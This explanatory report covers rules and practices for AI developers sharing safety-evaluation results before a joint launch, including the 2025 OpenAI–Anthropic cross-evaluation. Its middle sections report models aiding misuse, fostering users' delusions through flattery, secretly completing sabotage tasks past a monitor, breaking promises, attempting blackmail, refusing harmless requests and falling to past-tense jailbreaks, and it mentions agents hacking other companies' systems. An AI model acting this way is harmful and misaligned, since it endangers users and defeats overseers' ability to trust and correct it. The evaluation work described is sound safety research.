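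Federico Fusco, of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, compares binding duties like these with the voluntary federal process, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* He proposes that developers of sufficiently capable models confidentially notify a regulator before any harm occurs. This scheme would be more preventive, but rival developers would still not receive the evidence. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Australia's government also announced plans in November 2026 for a law that would require developers to allow independent evaluation and rapidly notify the government of incidents. The law has no draft or start date yet.

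Reporting duties can also discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if telling other companies about a problem triggers a duty to report it, companies will "rationally limit what they share". The Forum would keep the sharing of anomalies, near misses and other early signals voluntary, and require reports only for incidents above a clear threshold. B's unexplained runs would then not have to be reported. Critics may reasonably suspect that the industry is arguing for lighter regulation, but the concern is real for any joint decision. If B's lawyers fear that showing A the runs would amount to admitting a reportable incident, they will advise B to wait until it understands them, and by then the service may have launched. A reporting law could reduce the problem by basing the duty on the event itself, regardless of who else knows about it.

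### Early access and the White House Accord

The US government has asked developers for access to the models themselves, which no state law requires. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the government may request up to 30 days of access to a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also describes the access as a request.

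In a joint launch, a co-developer that counted as a trusted partner might have to wait for the government's access period to end before running its own tests. A, B and C would then need to plan their exchange of evidence around that period, or share written results while they waited for the model.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, is also voluntary. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that, under the Accord's four-point plan, an independent committee oversees the internal team that runs the controls. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the signing that Washington was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. On 4 December, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still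 quoted Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding".

The companies committed more firmly to some of the December milestones than to others. In the White House statement quoted by CNA, they agreed to the auditor and the internal team and committed to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to hold the board committee's meeting on time. By the end of December, they are also to announce a process for monitoring whether models get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.

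That last promise concerns the sort of behaviour B may have seen in its unexplained runs. If B had signed the Accord, its internal team should notice the runs, its auditor might examine them, and its board committee might ask about them, but A and C would hear nothing unless B chose to tell them. The Accord does create a group of informed outsiders. A partner could ask to see the auditor's conclusions as a condition of signing, without asking for the tests behind them.

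### The Paris call

The Paris declaration of November 2026, also known as the Paris call, is the only one of the new pledges that mentions sharing between AI companies. In the text published by Government.nl, the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and other early signs of serious harm "between companies and government, between governments or between AI companies". The commitment is weak, since the signatories agree only to strengthen existing arrangements and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

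Developers make a firmer promise elsewhere in the text, where they commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They don't say to whom, but presumably they mean the public, because they also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. This would help before a joint decision, because if two partners reported "High" biological risk on the same basis, neither would have to work out what the other meant. But the published findings would leave out the sensitive ones, which are more likely to change a decision.

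Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch government's page, dated a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, without Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements and still being updated. The wording also differs. The French presidency's text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the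 Dutch copy include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. A company that wants to rely on a partner's signature would be wise to ask which text the partner signed.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a more permanent institution. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

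Nearly everything else about the plan comes from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The planned body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

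*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of the report by 李, gives the fullest account of the planned remit. The body would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted that the centre had enough resources.

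None of the body's reported functions obliges one developer to show its results to another. If it set common test standards, partners could compare their results more easily. If it ran the tests itself, it would hold the results of several rivals and could tell A, B and C that their findings were inconsistent without showing any of them the details. It is not known whether its founders intend any of this.

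Membership is unsettled too. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards later if their models crossed the thresholds. Some people in the industry worried that the body would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. These competition concerns are serious and have led to proposals for antitrust exemptions. The gap in membership also matters for safety, because a company outside the body that planned a joint release with a member would have no assurance that both had tested to the same standard.

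There was no public sign by early December that the body had launched, and its enforcement powers remained undefined. For now it adds nothing to developers' obligations to one another.

### Who receives what

| Instrument | Who receives what | When | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Rivals that are members: vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Whenever a member chooses | No duty to share; recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes |
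| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Customers building on a model: technical description, capabilities and limitations | When they intend to integrate the model | Yes, with an exemption for some open models |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53(1)(a) and 55, Annex XI | Regulators: evaluation results and serious incidents for models with systemic risk | Results on request; incidents without undue delay | Yes |
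| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Makers of high-risk systems: what they need from suppliers in order to comply | As their written agreement provides | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| EU code of practice | Regulator: model report; customers: further information | Report usually by release; answers normally within 14 days | Voluntary to sign; signatories use it to show compliance |
| California, SB 53 | Public: framework and summarised results; state: incidents and risks from internal use | Summaries by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Yes |
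| New York, RAISE Act | Public: framework and reports; state: incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal government: access to the model | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No |
| White House Accord | The developer's own board committee and outside auditor: evidence on its internal controls | First milestones on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No |
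| Paris call | Public: non-sensitive findings; governments and possibly rivals: warnings of serious incidents | No dates | No |
| Planned Australian law | Government: incident notices; independent evaluators: access to models | No start date | Not yet drafted |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Launch planned by early 2027 | Does not exist yet |

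## What did OpenAI and Anthropic learn by testing each other's models?

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each found weaknesses in the other's models, and each found that its tests did not work as well on the other's models as on its own. The companies had already released all the models, so the results came too late to affect those decisions. The models are now old, and their scores are mainly useful as a record of what a rival's tests can reveal.

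### The terms of the exchange

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are general-purpose models, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

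Both companies ran their tests through the public API, the interface that software developers pay to use, so the models lacked the extra instructions and filters that products such as ChatGPT can add. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own model because they would have blocked the tests, but kept the refusals it had trained into the model.

The testers therefore had access to neither a helpful-only model nor the product as sold. They could judge how readily a model helped with a harmful request, but not how much harm it could do if it didn't refuse.

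The two companies did not have quite equal access to each other's models. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro because it did not work with their tools. The companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

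### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without trained refusals that played the part of users and invented situations for the model under test. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, in nearly all cases without information identifying the model under test.

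GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including ones about weapons, drugs and attacks on the public, when the tester's instructions encouraged them to. A direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 also cooperated with some harmful requests but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Filters that Bowman and colleagues did not test might have stopped many of these requests in practice.

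In its summary, Anthropic rates o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as its own models. But in the detailed results from its automated auditor, it groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. Both can be true, because "overall" covers many kinds of behaviour, but a partner who read only the summary could miss a weakness that matters a great deal in a product for the public.

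A second automated auditor investigated each model 50 times, choosing its own approaches. In these tests o3, which had often matched or beaten Claude in the earlier ones, did no better than the Claude 4 models. Model rankings can therefore change with the design of the test, even when the same company runs all the tests.

Anthropic also looked for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Every model except o3 struggled with this to some degree. In the worst cases, a simulated user described what seemed to be delusions. The model pushed back at first and suggested getting help, but began to encourage the user after a few turns. This happened at least occasionally with every model, and most often with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

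o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of conversations in Anthropic's extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Many of these refusals occurred in ordinary cybersecurity work, so a partner building a security tool on o3 might have cared more about them than about the misuse scores.

In the sabotage tests, a model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing the side task. Claude models succeeded at the side task significantly more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this gap to Claude being more capable in their test set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. They were not acutely concerned about sabotage or loss of control by any of the models.

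### What OpenAI found in Claude

The best-known figure from the exercise is Claude's refusal rate. Press accounts said that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions when unsure, and OpenAI also gives that figure. It comes from tests of hallucination, or stating false things as fact. OpenAI chose hard questions and turned off web browsing, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Claude refused in ordinary use.

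One of these tests asked for facts about real people and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any error. The Claude models made very few errors because they seldom answered. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often than the Claude models. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did, but it also hallucinated more.

Another test used short factual questions. Both Claude models refused a third of the history questions. On music, Sonnet 4 refused 81% and Opus 4 refused 62%. When Sonnet 4 answered a music question, it was right only a quarter of the time. Across the whole test, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the Claude models. The Claude models made fewer errors because they refused more questions, so a partner who saw only the error count would have overestimated their accuracy.

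How much Claude's frequent refusals matter depends on how the model is used. OpenAI accepts that a refusal is better than a false answer, but argues that refusing so often makes a model less useful. As a competitor, it had some interest in presenting Claude's caution as a defect. A hospital choosing a model to answer staff questions might prefer Claude based on the same figures.

Claude did well at following the instruction hierarchy, which is the order of priority among a model's built-in rules, the instructions of the business using it, and the user's requests. In one test, a user tried to extract a password the model had been told to protect, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. When users pressed the models to break earlier instructions, the Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3.

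The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. Claude was most vulnerable when the tester put a harmful request into the past tense, as if asking about history. o3 resisted this trick better, but it worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than on Claude or o3.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, such as lying about an action or deliberately performing badly. It ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each, having built them with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In one task, a model could get access to a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, and then breaking the promise would benefit it. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least overall. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before acting. On average, the two companies' models did almost equally well.

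OpenAI noticed that o3 usually wrote openly in its reasoning that it planned to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even as it misled people. OpenAI gives only a few examples, but if the pattern holds generally, a company could catch deception more easily in o3 than in Opus 4 by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI also found that both models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which makes low scheming rates harder to trust.

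### When the tests fit one company's models better

Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, and they gave specific reasons.

Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and most of its tests asked models to write tool calls as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own tool-calling mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, often by announcing a tool call and then not making it. Bowman and colleagues think this distorted the most complicated tests, such as those for deception, but not the findings on misuse or sycophancy.

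The content of a test can also favour one developer's models. OpenAI created its conversations about conflicting instructions by looking for weak points in its own models, then replayed them to Claude, which may have other weak points that those conversations did not test. OpenAI likewise developed nearly all its scheming tasks against its smaller reasoning models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, and o3 and o4-mini needed a modified version. In that version, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Bowman and colleagues did not think these rates were comparable with those for the other models.

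Tests built this way tend to be hardest on the models of the company that wrote them. A rival's model may then look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous error before a joint release.

Grading errors also affected the results. OpenAI's automatic grader gave Claude slightly lower marks than o3 and o4-mini for resisting jailbreaks, but OpenAI's researchers read the conversations and concluded that grading mistakes explained most of the gap. In one case, a user asked how a landlord could discreetly turn away families and disabled people. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria that apply equally to all applicants, and the grader counted this as giving in to the request. Claude often redirected users this way instead of refusing bluntly, and the grader judged blunt refusals more accurately.

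The tests counted some appropriate responses as failures. In one test, OpenAI told the models to speak only in poems, then presented a user whose friend seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. All the models dropped the verse and gave direct advice. This broke the test's rules, but OpenAI regards it as the right response.

The same problems would arise in the invented case if A ran its network tests on B's model. To interpret a low score, A would need the transcripts and probably help from an engineer at B. OpenAI and Anthropic could correct some of their errors because researchers read the conversations behind the scores.

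### How much was news to the tested company?

OpenAI says it already knew much of what Anthropic told it. Its own tests had shown that its reasoning models were more robust, and it was already working on sycophancy and misuse. OpenAI has a reason to say this, since admitting surprise would reflect badly on its testing. But it had previously reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak, which supports its claim on that point.

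The newer material for OpenAI came from unusual scenarios, which it says went beyond the areas it prioritised internally. Anthropic had tested whether models would leak evidence of wrongdoing to outsiders, and how they behaved in very long conversations that drifted into spiritual language. OpenAI describes the value of these tests mainly as additional confirmation that its models behaved well, so even here it does not identify a serious problem it had missed.

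Anthropic is less specific about what it learned. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's tests gave them new evidence on alignment, robustness and instruction following, but they do not list the findings that surprised them. Anthropic had already published several of Claude's more unusual behaviours, including that it may contact the press or authorities about apparent crimes. Anthropic's tests showed that OpenAI's models occasionally did the same. Neither company could have learned this from testing only its own models.

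Neither company reports delaying or changing a release because of the results. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, between the end of the tests and their publication. It says GPT-5 improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, and attributes part of the improvement on misuse to a new training technique. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 after the exercise and found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy, but did not attribute this to OpenAI's findings. Bowman and colleagues were also somewhat reassured that the models had been in public use for a while without major surprises, which is evidence that doesn't exist for an unreleased model.

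The companies also judged the work involved differently. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought that common software and standards would make them even easier. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that coordination took substantial logistical work, and they expected such exercises to remain a small part of the company's safety testing. They saw more promise in publishing the tests, so that any developer could use them without a partner. Publishing would spread methods more widely, but a developer that runs a published test on its own model still decides who sees the result.

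### Did Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access?

Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025, shortly before the reports came out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by letting programmers use Claude while building new GPT models.

There is no good evidence that the tests caused the ban. The alleged breach concerned programming. The tests had ended by early July, so the ban could not have cut them short. Neither company mentions the dispute in its report, and they published together after the ban.

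OpenAI's safety testers and its programmers both relied on access that Anthropic controlled, and a commercial dispute about the programmers could have left the testers without a model to test. Companies that agree to test each other's models before a joint release should guarantee testers' access separately, so that an unrelated dispute doesn't end it.

### The binding agreement of 2026

A year later, the two companies came close to legally committing to such tests, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published on 21 September 2026, which relies on one unnamed source. According to a Taiwanese summary, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed the agreement earlier that year. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would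 promise not to keep the other's data, to protect trade secrets. Both companies declined to comment.

Reports differ on what became of the proposed deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* presented the talks as continuing, while The Information's headline used the past tense to describe the companies as nearing a deal. The most detailed secondhand report, the Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, adds that the source did not know whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents hacked other companies' systems in July.

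Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because he took it from a summary on The AI Daily Brief. He suggests that a company's lawyers might object because a rival's written warning would become evidence against the company if it released the model anyway, but he doesn't show that this ended the talks. By early December there was no public sign that either company had signed.

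A signed agreement on these terms would have made the 2025 arrangement more dependable, but it would have been of limited use before a joint release because the terms left out unreleased models. A developer can also do some of this work alone. In 2026, Anthropic ran simulated tests on six of its own models and eight from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A partner can add relaxed filters and an early look at the results.

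SBS reports that at the All-In Summit on 15 September, Elon Musk suggested that rival developers review each other's models before release, much as scientists review each other's papers. This is closer to what A, B and C would need. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

OpenAI has since offered deeper access to outside organizations that do not sell competing models. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, these assessors may see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. Apollo will also examine some models that OpenAI has not yet released.

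## Does sharing results make a joint decision safer?

There is no public example of a release made safer because rival developers first compared their test results. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic came too late to be one. The argument for sharing therefore rests on probability theory and small-group experiments, while the main argument against it comes from mathematical models of races between rivals. Together, these arguments favour sharing among partners in a single launch, as long as their tests really differ and they discuss their findings before saying how they would vote.

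### When the most optimistic estimate wins

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when each of several agents can take some step alone. The agents all want what is best for everyone, but each one's estimate of the step's value contains a random error. A harmful step will still happen if one agent overestimates its value by enough, even if most of them recognize the harm. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the number of agents grows.

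In the model, V is the true value of the step, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. An agent wrongly judges a harmful step to be worthwhile when the error is larger than −V, which happens with probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

If N agents judge independently, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With three agents the mistake happens 40% of the time, and with four about half the time, even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which determines the outcome, moves further above it.

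Three rivals with similar models are in this position if each can release alone. A, B and C are not, at least on paper, because their agent service launches only if all three approve. They face the opposite problem, in which one company can block a good launch and the company with the most pessimistic estimate decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as equivalent with the sign reversed, and give UN Security Council vetoes as an example of the second.

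But joint arrangements often leave room to act alone, as Microsoft did in its Indian trial of GPT-4. If A, B and C disagreed, A could offer a similar service with other partners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern about AI development as a whole. Even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may determine the outcome.

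Bostrom and colleagues call the sharing of data and reasoning a "first line of defense" against the unilateralist's curse. An earlier draft, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, called fully shared information "ideal, when it is achievable". The published version drops that sentence and adds that complete sharing may not be desirable. Communication takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, the information may itself be dangerous, and people who have seen all the same facts may still disagree. Three companies negotiating a contract know who the others are, but some test transcripts do contain dangerous information.

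The model also includes remedies that don't require agents to share evidence. An agent who understands the situation can choose to act only if the estimated value exceeds zero by a safety margin. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best margin is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The group can also let one arbitrarily chosen member, such as the tallest, decide for everyone. With five agents, both rules do nearly as well on average as rules that rely on communication, and a simple majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

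This seriously challenges the case for sharing, since it suggests that a good rule can replace much of the disclosure. But the result depends on the model's assumption that every agent has a noisy estimate of the same quantity, so one agent's estimate can stand in for another's. A's finding about what the agent service can do inside a network cannot replace C's finding about how to get past the safeguards.

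Some critics think the curse is overrated. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that people wrongly treat it as a flaw that affects all agents, whatever their reasoning. The safety margin supports this objection, since agents who apply it correctly escape much of the harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that other pressures may have kept people from acting alone too often in the past. A company that wants to launch a product has little in common with Ellsberg. An employee or partner who objects to the launch resembles him more closely, and a group is more likely to take the objection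 seriously if it can see the evidence behind it.

### What three tests add to one

An invented example shows what determines the value of pooling results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent service has a serious flaw, and A, B and C each test it. Each test raises an alarm in 60% of cases where there is a flaw and in 5% of cases where there is none. The tests are independent in the sense that, if we knew whether the service had a flaw, learning one company's result would not change the probability of another's.

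Releasing a flawed system costs 19 times as much as holding back a safe one. If p is the probability of a flaw, the expected cost of releasing is 19p, and the expected cost of holding is 1 − p. Releasing is better when

19p < 1 − p, so p < 1/20 = 5%

This is the release threshold. At 10%, the companies should not launch without further evidence.

Now suppose that A decides on its own test, and the test is clean. A clean result occurs in 40% of flawed systems and 95% of safe ones. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

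P(flaw | A clean) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.895 = 4.5%

This is just below the threshold, so A releases. If A's test raises an alarm, the probability of a flaw is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or 57%, and A holds the system back. Under this policy, A releases a flawed system in 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of all cases and holds back a safe one in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%.

If the companies pool their results and all three are clean, the calculation becomes

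P(flaw | three clean) = (0.10 × 0.40³) / (0.10 × 0.40³ + 0.90 × 0.95³) = 0.0064 / 0.778 = 0.8%

They can release with much more confidence. If one test raises an alarm and the other two are clean, then

P(flaw | one alarm, two clean) = (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.40²) / (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.40² + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95²) = 0.0096 / 0.0502 = 19%

This is nearly four times the threshold, so a single alarm should stop the release even though two tests found nothing. Two or three alarms are even stronger evidence. Under this rule, a flawed system is released only if all three tests miss the flaw, which happens in 0.10 × 0.064 = 0.64% of cases. However, a false alarm on any one test now holds back a safe system, which happens in 0.90 × (1 − 0.857) = 12.8% of cases.

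| Evidence behind the decision | Risk when results are clean | Flawed system released | Safe system held | Total cost over 1,000 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's test alone | 4.5% | 4% | 4.5% | 805 |
| Three independent tests, any alarm stops release | 0.8% | 0.64% | 12.8% | 250 |
| The same test run by all three | 4.5% | 4% | 4.5% | 805 |

The last column counts each safe system held as 1 and each flawed system released as 19. Never launching would give a total of 900, so A's test alone is only slightly better than never launching, and pooling cuts the total by more than two thirds. Pooling holds back about two and a half more safe systems for each flawed release it prevents. A commercial team might well resent that, but it is worthwhile if a flawed release is 19 times as bad as holding a safe system.

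The companies could still disagree after sharing all their results. Suppose B thinks a flawed release is only four times as bad as a needless delay. Its threshold is then 1/5, or 20%. After one alarm and two clean tests, all three companies would agree that the risk is 19%, but B would want to launch while A and C would not. The companies therefore also need a way to settle disagreements about how much risk to accept.

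### What verdicts leave out

If each test gave only a yes or a no, A, B and C would get the same 0.64% without sharing results, as long as each voted honestly on its own test and one refusal was enough to stop the launch. Pooling results helps when they are more complicated than a yes or a no.

One such case is when each company has only weak evidence that the system is safe. Suppose each company's result is half as likely to come from a flawed system as from a safe one. Each company starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the system is flawed and halves them to 1 to 18, a risk of 5.3%, so all three would vote to hold. If they shared their results, the odds would fall to 1 to 72, a risk of 1.4%, and the service should be released.

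The other case, which A and C are in, is more dangerous. Serious harm requires both a capable agent and weak safeguards, and each company knows about only one of them. Suppose A knows the agent is capable but believes there is only a 4% chance of the safeguards failing, while C knows the safeguards are weak but believes there is only a 4% chance that the agent can do much damage. Each puts the risk at 4%, below the threshold, and signs, even though both conditions are present. The right to refuse offers no protection here, because neither company has a reason to use it unless they compare their findings.

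### When the companies have run the same test

The gain from pooling depends on how different the tests are. Suppose A, B and C all run the same test, and it always gives the same result on the same system. Three clean results then give no more information than one, so pooling doesn't help. The probability of a flaw is still 4.5%, and a flawed system is still deployed in 4% of cases.

If the companies do not notice this, they may be worse off than before. After three clean reports, they would estimate the risk at 0.8% when it is really 4.5%. That false sense of security could lead them to drop other precautions, such as a limited first release.

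Real tests probably lie between the two extremes. If the three tests are equally likely to be independent or to repeat one another, a flawed system goes out in 2.3% of cases, and three clean results leave a 2.8% risk that the system is flawed. This is a useful improvement on A's test alone, but a much smaller one than the companies would expect if they just counted reports.

The 2025 exchange suggests that developers' own tests differ, which makes their results more independent. Public question sets reduce that independence, because developers who all use them share the same blind spots. If a standards body required one common test, three clean results would be less informative than clean results from three different tests. The best arrangement is probably a common core, for comparison, plus tests that each company designs for itself.

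Identical tests can help when the behaviour in question is rare. B saw something strange in only a few runs, and if A and C repeated B's test many times, they could estimate how often it happens. This would reduce the effect of chance, but not of a mistake in the test's design. To know whether their tests were identical, the partners need to share their methods as well as their results.

### Facts that only one member knows

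Groups that are free to share information may still fail to discuss the important facts. Psychologists study this with tasks called hidden profiles, in which each member has part of the evidence and the best choice becomes clear only when the group combines it.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones. The others had four of each, and the remaining facts about all three were neutral. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, so the group had all the facts between them but no member did. The researchers warned everyone that members might have different information.

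Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. All seven of the divided groups that chose correctly contained at least two members who favoured that candidate before the discussion. Discussion did not correct the bias and seemed to strengthen it slightly. In one version of the experiment, 25% of the students with divided facts preferred the best candidate before the discussion, and 20% did afterwards.

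Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People tend to argue for the choice they already prefer, and a fact everyone knows has more chances to come up than a fact only one person knows. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to one. If A, B and C held an ordinary meeting, they would probably spend most of it on the public features of the service and the results all three had in common.

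Later research supports the general pattern. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering almost 4,800 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only some members knew and 0.32 for general openness. It fell to 0.21 in the eight studies that measured performance objectively, for example by profit or a simulation score, so the larger numbers may partly reflect how researchers judged success. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) studied groups of three, the same size as the invented partnership, and found that decision quality depended only on how much the group discussed the facts that not every member knew.

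Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared more when their members were similar and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. Teams with the most to gain from sharing therefore tended to share less. Three companies with different specialities, different legal advice and some commercial rivalry have much to gain from sharing but many reasons to hold back.

The order of discussion can make a large difference. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment in which 40% of groups found the best answer when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they gave their preferences first. In a related experiment, 61% of people who didn't know the others' preferences solved the problem, compared with 28% of those who did. A's announcement that the service is fit to launch is such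 a preference. If the companies begin by comparing verdicts, they may never discuss the findings that contradict them.

Groups also did better when members knew who had which information. For A, B and C, this could be as simple as a list of the tests each company has run. In a hiring task, Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why, which improved both the exchange of information and the decision. Assigning members to argue for particular options brought out more of the facts divided among them, but in one experiment it did not improve the decision.

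Sharing information is also not always enough. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly after every fact had come out, because people give more weight to evidence that fits their first opinion. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 65 studies that found a strong correlation of 0.56 between a group's decision quality and the share of facts divided among its members that the group brought out. Even so, a company that has already told its investors about the launch may read its partner's bad result as a fault in the test.

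These experiments are an imperfect guide to a launch decision. Most participants were probably not experts, the stakes were low, and researchers arranged the facts so that each person's share pointed to the wrong answer, whereas real companies' evaluation results may agree with one another. Companies can also withhold facts deliberately, which the students had no reason to do, so getting evidence into the discussion could be harder outside the laboratory.

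### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

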